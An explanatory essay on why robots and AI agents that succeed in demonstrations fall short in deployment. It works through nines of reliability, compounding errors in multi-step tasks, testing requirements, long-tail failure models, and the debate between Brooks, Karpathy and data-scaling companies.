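# The gap between robot demonstrations and dependable deployment, and whether AI agents share it

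## What a success rate says about daily work

Roboticists have long worried about the gap between demonstration and deployment, and people now raise the same concern about AI agents. A machine that does well in a demonstration, under conditions its makers chose, may not do well in regular work for a customer without the developers at hand. Specialists disagree about how hard this gap is to close. Part of the difficulty is that nearly identical success rates can describe very different working days.

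A robot's success rate is the share of its attempts that meet a stated criterion, such as putting the right item in a sealed and labelled bag. *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (RoboHorizon, 2026) gives a packing rate of 165 items an hour for one warehouse installation. At that rate, a robot with a 99% success rate fails about 1.65 times an hour, or about thirteen times in an eight-hour shift. A robot with a 99.99% success rate fails about once in 60 hours. The 99% robot needs somebody nearby all day, even though its success rate is less than one percentage point lower.

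Engineers count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. Amazon's *Vulcan Pick* reports that a robotic system handled more than 12,000 customer orders over six months in an active warehouse, with a success rate above 90%. That is a little over one nine, and at exactly 90% about 1,200 orders would have failed. Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, says it has roughly halved the rate at which its robots get stuck and call for a person (*Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, Fortune, 2026). That is a worthwhile improvement, equal to about three-tenths of a nine.

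The failures that remain at 99% usually come from different faults. Ultra, which runs packing robots in customers' warehouses, describes in Physical Intelligence (2026) a "long tail" of problems arising from varied items, soft packaging, differing workflows and other machinery. Each kind of failure in a long tail is rare, but together they make up much of the remaining failure rate. If a hundred kinds each affect one item in 20,000, together they cause half the failures of a 99% robot. Any one of them occurs about once in 120 hours of packing, and fixing it raises the success rate by 0.005 percentage points.

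### From failures to interventions

A robot that drops a bag and picks it up again loses a few seconds, but one that jams the sealing machine stops work until a person comes. An intervention is any time a person has to help, correct or reset the system, and the mean time between interventions is the working time divided by the number of interventions. If every failure needs a person, the 99% packing robot averages 36 minutes between interventions. If it recovers from nine in ten failures on its own, it averages six hours, the same as if its success rate rose to 99.9% and every failure still needed a person.

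An interviewee in Robotics and Automation News (2026) says designers should plan for robots to run at least an hour without human help, and warns that adding this endurance after a successful pilot is clumsy. A robot that handles 165 items an hour and cannot recover from its own failures needs a success rate of about 99.4% to average an hour between interventions.

A robot's speed also affects how often people have to step in. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) ran a humanoid robot at a packing conveyor for an hour. It completed 124 tasks with a success rate of 82.7%, and a person had to step in every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 times. In simulation, the company also compared two versions of its policy, the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Training the policy on sped-up examples raised the success rate slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, and more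 than doubled the tasks completed per hour, but the mean time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39. A faster robot makes more attempts in an hour, so it also fails more times. A buyer who sees only the success rate would pick the faster version and might not expect staff to have to intervene nearly twice as often.

The policy in that trial was a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), treats autonomy as a matter of how much a robot depends on human help to do its work, including recovering from failures. This measure is closer to what a customer pays for than the success rate is.

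### Why long tasks fail more often

Most useful tasks are sequences of steps. If a task has *t* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. A twenty-step task therefore succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must be about 99.95% reliable.

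The same calculation applies to a language-model agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Such an agent working for an airline might look up a reservation, check the fare rules, ask the passenger which flight she wants, and rebook her.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to calculate how long a task a model can finish. The model has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps when *p* is 99% and about 693 when it is 99.9%. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same reasoning to task length instead of number of steps. If the risk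 of failure is constant throughout a task, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by a certain fixed length.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent, that *p* stays constant, and that the machine never repairs a mistake. Real systems break these assumptions, so the estimated success rate can be too high or too low.

Failures can cluster on the same orders. If 1% of orders contain a bag that the gripper cannot hold, and every step on those orders fails, then each step succeeds 99% of the time and so does the whole task. If instead each failure occurs on a different order, a task of twenty steps at 99% succeeds 80% of the time. The true figure can be anywhere between 80% and 99%, and the 82% from the formula is near the bottom of that range.

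Retrying helps even more. If a robot that misses a grasp gets a second try at the same odds, its success rate on that step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing twenty such steps in a row rises from 12% to 82%. This works only if the robot notices the miss and the miss has done no harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a physical failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

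A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then told them each turn which word to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in that test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the chance that its total was still correct had fallen below one half. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. For models that do, a success rate measured on single steps will overstate how well they perform on long tasks.

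Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a curve of success against task length cannot show this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because runs on hard tasks fail early and those that remain are mostly on easy tasks. Distinguishing the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task and some further assumptions.

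### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system completes *n* independent attempts without a failure. How high could its real failure rate *f* still be? The usual convention is to look for the rate at which so clean a record would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming no deaths or no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They give the rule for *n* above 30. For 20 runs without a failure, which would make a respectable demonstration, the exact equation shows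 only that the success rate is about 86% or better, at the same confidence level.

Supporting a claim of 99.99% success takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The packing robot would need 182 hours to make them, or 23 eight-hour shifts. A machine whose task lasts an hour would need nearly three and a half years, running day and night. A robot with a true success rate of 99.99% would pass this test only one time in twenty. To have an even chance of passing, a robot would need a true failure rate of about one in 43,000. If it fails once during the test, the number of attempts needed rises to roughly 47,000.

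| Success rate | Nines | Time between failures at 165 items an hour | Twenty steps at this rate each | Attempts without failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one | 3.6 minutes | 12% | 29 |
| 99% | two | 36 minutes | 82% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | three | 6 hours | 98% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | four | 61 hours | 99.8% | about 30,000 |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the standard error computed from a perfect record is zero, which looks like certainty but does not establish that the true probability of success is one.

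The rule also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Thirty thousand attempts with rigid boxes provide almost no evidence about soft bags. Strictly speaking, a policy retrained after a failure is a new policy, so its count restarts at zero.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a system with a 90% success rate makes five independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

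The higher figure applies when someone can easily check the results and discard the failures, as with code that has good tests. It also applies to making a demonstration video, since a robot that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The lower figure applies when a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, because each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

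Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that a system succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. The researchers estimate pass^k by running each task more than *k* times and calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. A task with 18 successes in 20 runs scores 55% for *k* = 5.

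Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives pass^k only if the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, lists independent and identically distributed trials among its assumptions. If an agent always completes nine of ten tasks and never completes the tenth, its success rate is 90%. On a task picked at random, its chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts is also 90%, and so is its chance of succeeding at least once. Another agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task has the same success rate, but if its attempts are independent, its chance of five successes is 59% and its chance of at least one is 99.999%.

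Agents tested so far fall somewhere between failing at random and always failing on the same tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with about 0.03% if the tasks had been equally hard. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%, compared with almost 100% and almost 0% if the tasks had been equally hard. Zhao cites a similar pattern in runs by METR, which measures what AI agents can do. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the outcomes were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

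A manager deploying the system can learn which tasks it tends to fail and give those to people. But when failures are scattered unpredictably across tasks, excluding some tasks won't help, and a person or an automated check has to review every result.

### What remains in dispute

Going from a 99% success rate to 99.99% means removing 99 of every 100 remaining failures. The arithmetic above doesn't show whether that takes one more round of training or ten more years of engineering. The main dispute among roboticists is how much work these later gains in reliability take. The other dispute is whether software agents need as much work. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once and restore a test database after each failure, whereas a robot has to pack its 30,000 items one at a time.

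## The roboticists' argument that the last failures cost the most

Rodney Brooks has estimated how long each additional nine of reliability takes. He directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, written in July 2024, draws on his almost five decades in the field. Under his third law, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and succeeds 99.9% of the time. After that, "Every 10 more years gets another 9 in reliability." A skill first demonstrated in a laboratory in 2024 would therefore reach 99.9% in 2034 at the earliest, and 99.99% around 2044.

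Brooks's other two laws concern the people around the robot. The first is that a robot must do at least as much as its looks lead people to expect, or they will not accept it. The second is that a robot sharing a space with people must not stop them from doing what they need to do, particularly while it is failing. He gives the example of driverless cars in San Francisco and Austin that drove up to burning buildings, could not handle the situation and stopped, sometimes on top of the fire hoses. The firefighters could neither move the cars nor communicate with them. A stalled car may only delay its operator by a few minutes but do much more harm to other people, so the success rate a robot needs depends partly on how its failures affect them.

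Brooks begins his case for the third law in the laboratory, where graduate students who have worked hard on an idea and want to show that it is plausible help the robot through the demonstration. A customer has nobody standing by, he writes, on "the 8,354th attempt" at something that has worked many times before, when an object lies in a slightly different place or a person does something unexpected. A robot with a 99.9% success rate would have failed about eight times by then. Brooks thinks customers need to be able to assume that a robot will work, and will otherwise start to wonder whether it is worth having.

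The developers also cannot list the failures in advance. They have to put the robot to work, see what goes wrong, and change the design to prevent it from happening again, which Brooks says takes many years even after the first product ships. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, described one such fault in his company's robots in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). A few robots that had been in the field for a while began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over time, until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault took thousands of steps to appear, so it would not have shown up in a short demonstration.

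Brooks returned to the subject in a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*. He listed abilities he considered ready for commercial use and roughly when each had matured. Planning a path across a flat map had been ready for 20 years. Steering around moving obstacles had matured within the past ten years, and building maps automatically from camera images only within the past three. He also said that newcomers keep making the mistake of thinking robotics is about specifying motions. In his view, it is about deciding what forces to apply and when, and the motions result from those forces and the physics of whatever the robot touches. A video records the motions but gives little indication of whether the same grip would have held a heavier bag. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may also show the one success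 in a hundred attempts.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy reached a similar view at Tesla, where he led self-driving development from 2017 to 2022. Around 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo gave him a faultless ride through Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he said "every single nine is the same amount of work." He guessed that his team got through two or three nines in five years and said more remained.

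Karpathy says he is very unimpressed by demonstrations, though a little less so by those that visitors can try themselves. A product has to work in all the situations its makers did not choose, and they have to fix each kind of bad behaviour that appears. He adds that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has serious consequences, which he thinks is true of production software but not of many other jobs.

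Even if each nine of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on) takes the same amount of work to add, the last failures each take the most work to prevent. Raising a robot's success rate from zero to 90% prevents 90 failures in every 100 tasks. The second nine prevents nine more, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.09, so the work per failure prevented rises tenfold with each nine.

People who put robots into factories describe the same difficulty. Thomas Brown is a senior engineering director at Jabil, a contract manufacturer that builds and uses robots. In Buntz (2026), *The 2 a.m. problem*, he says that making something work 80% of the time is straightforward, but "Getting to 99.9% reliability is exponentially more difficult." He also asks what happens when a robot breaks down at two in the morning. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reports that Mikell Taylor, who leads robotics strategy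 at General Motors, said reliability separates impressive demonstrations from systems that survive daily use.

Brown and Karpathy agree that the later work is hard, but their words imply different amounts of it. Going from 80% to 99.9% reliability cuts the failure rate 200-fold, or by about 2.3 nines. On Karpathy's account, that takes 2.3 times the work of a single nine, which is a lot but hardly exponential. Brown was probably speaking loosely. Still, it matters greatly to a company planning a product whether each nine takes the same work as the last or many times more. A small model shows what that depends on.

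### A model of failure causes

Suppose that a robot's failures have many separate causes, such as a bag that slips, a reflection that hides an edge or a cable that works loose. Number the causes from the most frequent to the rarest, and let *f*(*i*) be the share of tasks that cause *i* spoils. Assume that no task fails for two reasons at once, that engineers fix the most frequent cause first, and that every fix takes the same effort. After *n* fixes, the failure rate is the sum of what remains:

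*R*(*n*) = *f*(*n* + 1) + *f*(*n* + 2) + *f*(*n* + 3) + …

The cost of the next nine depends on how quickly these frequencies fall.

They might fall geometrically, so that each cause is a fixed fraction *r* as common as the one before it. Every fix then multiplies the failure rate by *r*, which gives *R*(*n*) = *R*(0) · *r*^*n*. A further nine takes *m* fixes, where *r*^*m* = 1/10, so

*m* = ln 10 / ln(1/*r*).

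If each cause of failure is nine-tenths as common as the one before, *m*, the number of fixes needed to add a nine of reliability, is about 22. The formula doesn't depend on the starting failure rate, so the fifth nine takes as many fixes as the second. Karpathy's "march of nines" describes this pattern, in which each nine takes the same amount of work.

The frequencies might instead follow a power law, *f*(*i*) = *c* / *i*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1. Rare causes are then much more numerous. For large *n* an integral approximates the sum:

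*R*(*n*) ≈ *c* · *n*^(1 − *a*) / (*a* − 1).

To cut this tenfold, the total number of fixes has to grow from *n* to some larger number *n*′ such that (*n*′/*n*)^(*a* − 1) = 10. Hence

*n*′ = *n* · 10^(1/(*a* − 1)).

Each additional nine now multiplies the total work so far by a hundred when *a* is 1.5, by ten when *a* is 2, and by about three when *a* is 3.

The table compares two imaginary robots that both fail on 82% of tasks before anyone has fixed anything.

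| Success rate | Total fixes if each cause is nine-tenths as common as the one before | Total fixes if frequencies fall as 1/*i*² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 5 |
| 99% | 42 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 64 | 500 |
| 99.99% | 86 | 5,000 |

The power-law robot gets to 90% with a quarter of the work the other robot needs, because a handful of causes produce most of its early failures. An investor who watched both projects up to that point would probably back the power-law robot. But getting it from 99.9% to 99.99% takes 4,500 more fixes, compared with 22 for the other robot. Rapid progress towards a good demonstration is therefore poor evidence of how much work remains, even if the demonstration is honest.

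The current failure rate is poor evidence too. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines a self-driving car that meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles, the testers see every kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles, they see about 1% of them, and fixing those only reduces the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles. The two cars would have the same safety record when testing begins. Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if the tail of rare surprises is heavy enough, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make the car acceptably safe.

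### The cost of finding a rare failure

Engineers have to see a failure before they can fix it. At 165 items an hour, the packing robot takes about 61 hours to produce one example of a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks. One example may not be enough to identify the cause.

The last cause of failure to fix to reach 99.9% occurs once in about 9,300 tasks for the geometric robot in the table, and once in 500,000 for the power-law robot. One packing robot would need about 3,000 hours, or more than a year of daily eight-hour shifts, to encounter the power-law robot's rarer failure. A hundred robots doing the same work would encounter it in about 30 hours. A company with a large fleet can therefore find rare failures that a company with ten robots in a test hall may not see for years.

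Software engineers ran into this problem long ago. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain a pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. If a program had only one bug, the chance that it would remain and cause the next test to fail would fall exponentially with testing. In large systems, even when programmers fix every bug that the tests expose, the chance that test number *t* fails falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. Each extra nine of reliability therefore takes ten times as many tests as the one before.

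In the same model, the number of bugs corrected grows with the logarithm of *t*, so each nine takes the same number of corrections. Karpathy could be right that the repairs for each nine take constant work, even though the search for bugs grows tenfold each time. If frequencies instead fall as 1/*i*², each nine requires going ten times further down the list, to causes a hundred times rarer, and so takes a hundred times as many tasks as the last.

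If finding failures limits engineers' progress, and each nine takes ten times as many tasks as the last, then Brooks's steady ten years per nine requires the number of tasks to grow by about 26% a year. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, two or three nines in five years, would require that number to multiply by 2.5 to 4 every year. A fleet that stayed the same size would take longer to reach each successive nine.

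Makers cannot avoid the problem by testing longer in their own building. Brady and colleagues report from their software development experience that a debugging team improves a program quickly and then reaches diminishing returns. When someone else starts testing it, important bugs often soon turn up, because the first team had fixed the bugs that its own way of using the program exposed. Brooks insists on discovering failures in customers' hands for the same reason.

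Deploying more machines uncovers rare failures, but each one happens to somebody. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driverless taxi companies meet more unusual situations as they put more cars into more cities. A hundred extra cars in a familiar city mostly reveal existing causes of failure sooner, whereas the first car in a new city may introduce new ones.

### How well the argument holds up

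Brooks's figure of ten years per nine is a generalisation from his own career. He gives no data for it and does not define an attempt or a failure. He leaves room for exceptions when he says he has "rarely seen" a deployed robot use a technology less than ten years after its laboratory demonstration. The maturing times in his 2025 talk are also his own judgements, and he gives no success rates for them. He has a commercial interest as well, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots and he is sceptical of the humanoids that rivals are developing. His view still deserves attention because he has shipped more robots than almost any of his critics, but it should be checked against measurements.

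Rare failures may explain only part of the decade. Brooks's law covers the time needed to make a technology cheap as well as dependable. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told the panel covered by Broadband Breakfast that customers typically need two to three years to adjust their operations and grow comfortable with robots. Better reliability might shorten that period but would not eliminate it.

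Karpathy's figure of two or three nines in five years also works out to one nine every 20 to 30 months, four to six times Brooks's rate. Karpathy was unsure of the number himself, and Tesla had far more money and machines than a typical robotics company. Both men support the broad claim that the work continues long after a good demonstration, but their figures differ too much to establish a rate.

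Progress looks faster still in a more recent case, Xiaomi's humanoid robot, which feeds nuts to a machine in the company's car factory. Xiaomi says the robot's success rate rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% four months later, as reported in Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). That is nearly a fivefold cut in failures, or about seven-tenths of a nine. At the same pace, the robot would reach 99.9% in another seven or eight months.

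There are good reasons not to extrapolate that far. The March trial lasted three hours, enough for only about 140 attempts at the production line's fastest required pace of one cycle every 76 seconds. Chip.pl notes that nobody outside the company knows how it counts attempts, how often people had to intervene, or whether 98% will hold as the batches of parts change. The same robot has reached 90% on two newer tasks. The gain also falls in the range where both robots in the table need fewer than 50 further fixes, so it is weak evidence of which one Xiaomi's robot resembles. The gain is still evidence against a version of the argument in which every nine, including the second, takes a decade.

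Nobody quoted here has measured how the frequencies of robot failures fall from the most common to the rarest. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides. The closest measurement is of software bugs. In the commercial products that Brady and colleagues discuss, the frequencies of the more common bugs match a power law with *a* = 2, and those of the rarer bugs match the geometric case. If robot failures followed that pattern, the number of fixes needed for each additional nine of reliability would rise at first and later level off, though the search for causes would keep growing. But the comparison is weak because a gripper, unlike mainframe software, wears out and has to handle soft bags.

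Another assumption of the model is that fixes work. Occasional failed fixes would not matter much, since Brady and colleagues get much the same result with corrections that are only 85% effective. Retraining a neural network is less predictable, because engineers cannot simply correct a faulty line of code. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that training networks end to end, from sensor readings straight to driving, makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, though he says the explanation is not settled.

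The list of causes may also change while engineers work through it. Brown says that small changes to a product or a production line can invalidate an automated system and force costly redevelopment. A robot that had reached three nines on last year's packaging might then fall back to one or two. The model leaves this out, so it will underestimate the difficulty in factories that often change products.

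The assumption that each fix removes only one cause errs in the other direction. Some fixes do remove only one, since reseating Agility's cable would not help a robot see through glare. But many perception failures may share a source. If a driverless car mistakes people in yellow raincoats for road signs, better training on clothing might also help it recognize cyclists, road workers and children in costume. Far fewer than 4,500 repairs could then remove the last 4,500 causes on the power-law robot's list.

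Brooks accepts part of this reasoning. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2024, he writes that special cases take decades to discover and fix unless developers carefully restrict where they use a system. He says chess programs avoided the problem with brute computing power because nothing unexpected can appear on a chessboard, whereas a driver may meet tornadoes, tumbleweed or sheets of styrofoam. People cope with these using general abilities unrelated to driving, and a machine without such abilities needs training for each of a million rare events. Brooks doubts that more computing power will supply those abilities. If larger models trained on more data did acquire them, counting causes of failure one at a time would greatly overstate the work.

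## The argument that data and scale will remove rare failures

Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI, which train general-purpose models for robots, both argue that a large model with enough varied experience of handling objects will learn general recovery skills, and that these skills will cover cases nobody listed in advance. They do not expect to work through failures one cause at a time.

In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from late 2025, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence explained how his company came to this view. Roboticists long believed that enough engineers could write code for everything a robot might meet, he said, but the world proved too complex. They then divided the work into perception, planning and control, and trained a separate program for each. This worked better, but the programs failed where one passed its results to the next.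 Physical Intelligence now trains a single vision-language-action model. The company starts from a model already trained on text and images from the internet, so that the robot has some common sense about situations it has never experienced.

Generalist calls the missing ability physical commonsense. A person taking a book from a tightly packed shelf nudges it sideways to make room for their fingers, and someone losing their grip on a heavy object puts it down and grips it again. Generalist describes such skills as "difficult to describe, impossible to program", but thinks a model can learn them from enough recordings of people handling things.

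A single regrasping skill could then handle both slipping bags and bottles. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a robot that learned to put a block into a bowl from five minutes of examples. The robot also removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, although none of the examples included the paper. The company gives no success rate for this. The same ability can also cause trouble. Some models that had learned only to place one block in one bowl began sorting blocks by color, which would be a new kind of failure on a packing line.

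### What GEN-0 showed

The companies are confident largely because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates a model's error to the amount of training data, its size or the computing power used to train it. It is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same fraction.

Generalist published one for robots in November 2025, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. GEN-0 learned from 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The researchers trained copies of the model on different amounts of this data, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. They measured how far the model's predicted next action differed from the action in recordings that they had kept out of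 training. This prediction error *L* followed

*L*(*D*) = (*D*₀ / *D*)^*α*,

where *D* is the number of recorded action sequences in the first stage of training, and *D*₀ and *α* are constants fitted for each set of tasks. More data reduced the error on all 16. The size of the model mattered too. Models with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, stopped benefiting from extra data early on, while models with six or seven billion kept improving.

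Generalist also tested some of the models on real robots. With only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, the models trained on more data in the first stage succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99% "in certain cases", came from combining the full dataset with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. GEN-0 therefore still needed a lot of task-specific data to do particular jobs well.

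Generalist wrote, when it announced its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, that GEN-0 had not performed well enough for commercial use. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the tasks the company used to compare the two models. Generalist said a useful robot had to be reliable, fast, and able to improvise when something unexpected happened.

### How much data each nine needs

Suppose a robot's failure rate *R* follows a power law in the amount of data *N*:

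*R* = *k* · *N*^(−*b*).

Each additional nine of reliability takes 10^(1/*b*) times as much data, by the same algebra as for the power-law list of failure causes. That is ten times as much if *b* is 1 and a hundred times as much if *b* is 0.5. Going from 90% to 99.99% adds three nines, so it takes a thousand times as much data in the first case and a million times as much in the second.

If a robot learned only from failures it had already met, and its *i*-th most common cause of failure occurred at a rate proportional to 1/*i*², as for one of the imaginary robots in the previous section, its *b* would be 0.5. General recovery skills could raise *b*, so that each later nine would require a smaller increase in data. Or they could lower only *k*, in which case the robot would start with fewer failures but still need a hundred times as much data for each nine.

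Published scaling laws mostly concern prediction error, not task success, so *b* is rarely known. Generalist's *α* cannot be substituted for it, because prediction error is an average over all the moments in a recording, most of which are ordinary. If awkward situations take up one moment in 10,000, and the model's error is ten times larger there, they contribute only about 0.1% of the average. The average could halve while the robot handled those situations no better. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction error did not reliably track success, and measured success directly.

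They trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks, including pushing a peg into a hole, with training sets of hundreds to thousands of demonstrations. The failure rate followed a power law, but *b* depended heavily on how tight the fit was. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) collected results from 327 papers and fitted a separate power law to each experiment that had enough data points. The formula above gives very different data requirements for the two sets of measurements.

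| Measurement | *b* | Times more data for each nine |
|---|---|---|
| Peg with 10 mm clearance, Xu and colleagues | 0.72 | about 25 |
| Peg with 4 mm clearance, Xu and colleagues | 0.19 | about 180,000 |
| Familiar tasks, average in Sartor and Thompson | 0.389 | about 370 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, average in Sartor and Thompson | 0.155 | about 2.8 million |
| Real robots, average in Sartor and Thompson | 0.357 | about 630 |

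The larger figures are not forecasts, because nobody has checked whether the same curves continue to 99.9% success. The typical experiment in Sartor and Thompson's collection varied the amount of data only tenfold, and the best success rates averaged 67%. But these results may understate what large models gain from data, since most of the papers date from 2023 and 2024 and the models were often small. Xu and colleagues found that on one task, rolling a ball to a target, extra data made no predictable difference until they used a larger network.

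The table may also be too optimistic. Sartor and Thompson's formula includes a constant error that remains however much data a model has, and the table sets this to zero. If a robot cannot see the edge of a hole, more examples may not help much. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the estimated smallest clearance it could ever manage from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm.

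Getting the first nine of reliability can be quick. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), four people spent an afternoon collecting enough data to train robots to fold towels and unplug chargers with about 90% success in places the robots had not seen. The researchers found that variety mattered, and recommended collecting data in about 32 environments, with a different object in each. Sartor and Thompson give the scaling exponents from that work as 0.446 to 0.844. If these also govern the success rate, a second nine, or 99% success, would take roughly 500 to 5,600 environments.

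### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robots will get enough data soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need recordings that pair video with the movements that produced it, and the internet has no comparable supply. The largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting enough data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years. Goldberg accepts that models trained on data will eventually surpass conventional engineering, but thinks the public and investors may not wait that long.

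Generalist's collection is already much larger. Its 270,000 hours amount to about 31 years, and in November 2025 the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, it would take about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure, or about 11 if the pace doubled every year. The comparison is rough, since nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a language model, or that an hour of reading is equivalent to an hour of handling objects.

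Rare events are a harder problem because they are rare in the data too. If a packing fault affects one item in 500,000, then 270,000 hours of packing at 165 items an hour would contain about 90 examples. If only 1% of those hours showed packing, they would probably contain just one. A general-purpose dataset has to cover thousands of other jobs, so the companies' argument depends on models learning from related events, such as other kinds of jam or slip.

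### Where more data could come from

One source of data is people wearing recording devices while they work. Generalist says it trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 on such recordings, without any data from robots. In its view, teleoperation produces stiff movements because operators face delays and feel little of what the robot touches. It says its handheld devices let people work almost as they would with bare hands, so the recordings include quick corrections and recoveries.

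But more corrections do not always make better training data. Xu and colleagues compared two simulated demonstrators, a cautious one that realigned the peg before inserting it and one that inserted it directly. The direct demonstrator failed about half the time at 5 mm clearance, but a policy trained only on its successes could handle tighter holes. They think the realignments made the cautious demonstrations harder to learn from because similar camera images led to different movements. A policy with a memory of its recent actions might do better.

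Ordinary videos of people are plentiful, but Goldberg says that recovering precise three-dimensional movements from them is still very difficult. Videos can still help, though. NVIDIA reports that its GR00T N1.5 model succeeded on 15% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, and on 55% after further training that included human videos of those objects. This is useful progress, but still well short of 90% reliability.

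Robots already at work can supply data that matches their jobs. Hausman expects this to become the largest source of data, because customers pay for the work that produces it. Goldberg also favors collecting data this way. Unlike Hausman, he would first get the robots working by combining learned models with conventional methods for planning and controlling movement, whose parts engineers can test and repair separately. Hausman thinks dividing the problem into such parts is what held robotics back.

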